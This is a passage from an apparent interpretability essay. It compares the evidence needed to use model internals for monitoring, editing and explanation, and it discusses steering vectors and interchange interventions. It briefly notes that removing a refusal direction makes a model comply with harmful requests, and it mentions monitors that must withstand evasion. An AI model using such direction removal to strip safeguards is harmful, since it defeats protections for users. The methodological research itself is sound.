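| Use | Evidence needed | Result that would count against the method |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A correlation that holds on new inputs, including attempts at evasion | Many missed cases or false alarms on unfamiliar prompts |
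| Edit | The intended change across the inputs that matter, with little change elsewhere | No effect, the opposite effect or side effects on some inputs |
| Explanation | A high-level model whose predictions hold under matched interventions | A matched intervention that gives a different output from the one predicted |

Someone who only wants to edit a model doesn't need to explain how the edit works. A company that wants more polite answers can accept a vector that works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, provided it has tested the vector on the kinds of prompts its customers send. Those tests need to cover individual results as well as the average effect, because steering can fail or backfire on some inputs. Edits may also interfere with one another, so a developer who plans to use two together has to test them together. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits to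 a model's knowledge do not combine reliably.

A user who wants an explanation needs more than control, and a pragmatic approach still allows for explanations. Google DeepMind accepts testing a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task when the aim is to understand a model. In its example, if a single direction mediates refusal, removing that direction should make a model comply with harmful requests.

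The prediction was correct, but it would also have been correct if the direction represented the harmfulness of a request rather than the decision to refuse. In a good proxy task for an explanation, rival explanations must predict different results. For refusal, that means swapping the direction's value between requests and asking the model whether each one is harmful. This swap is an interchange intervention, so the pragmatic standard and causal abstraction can require the same experiment for questions of explanation.
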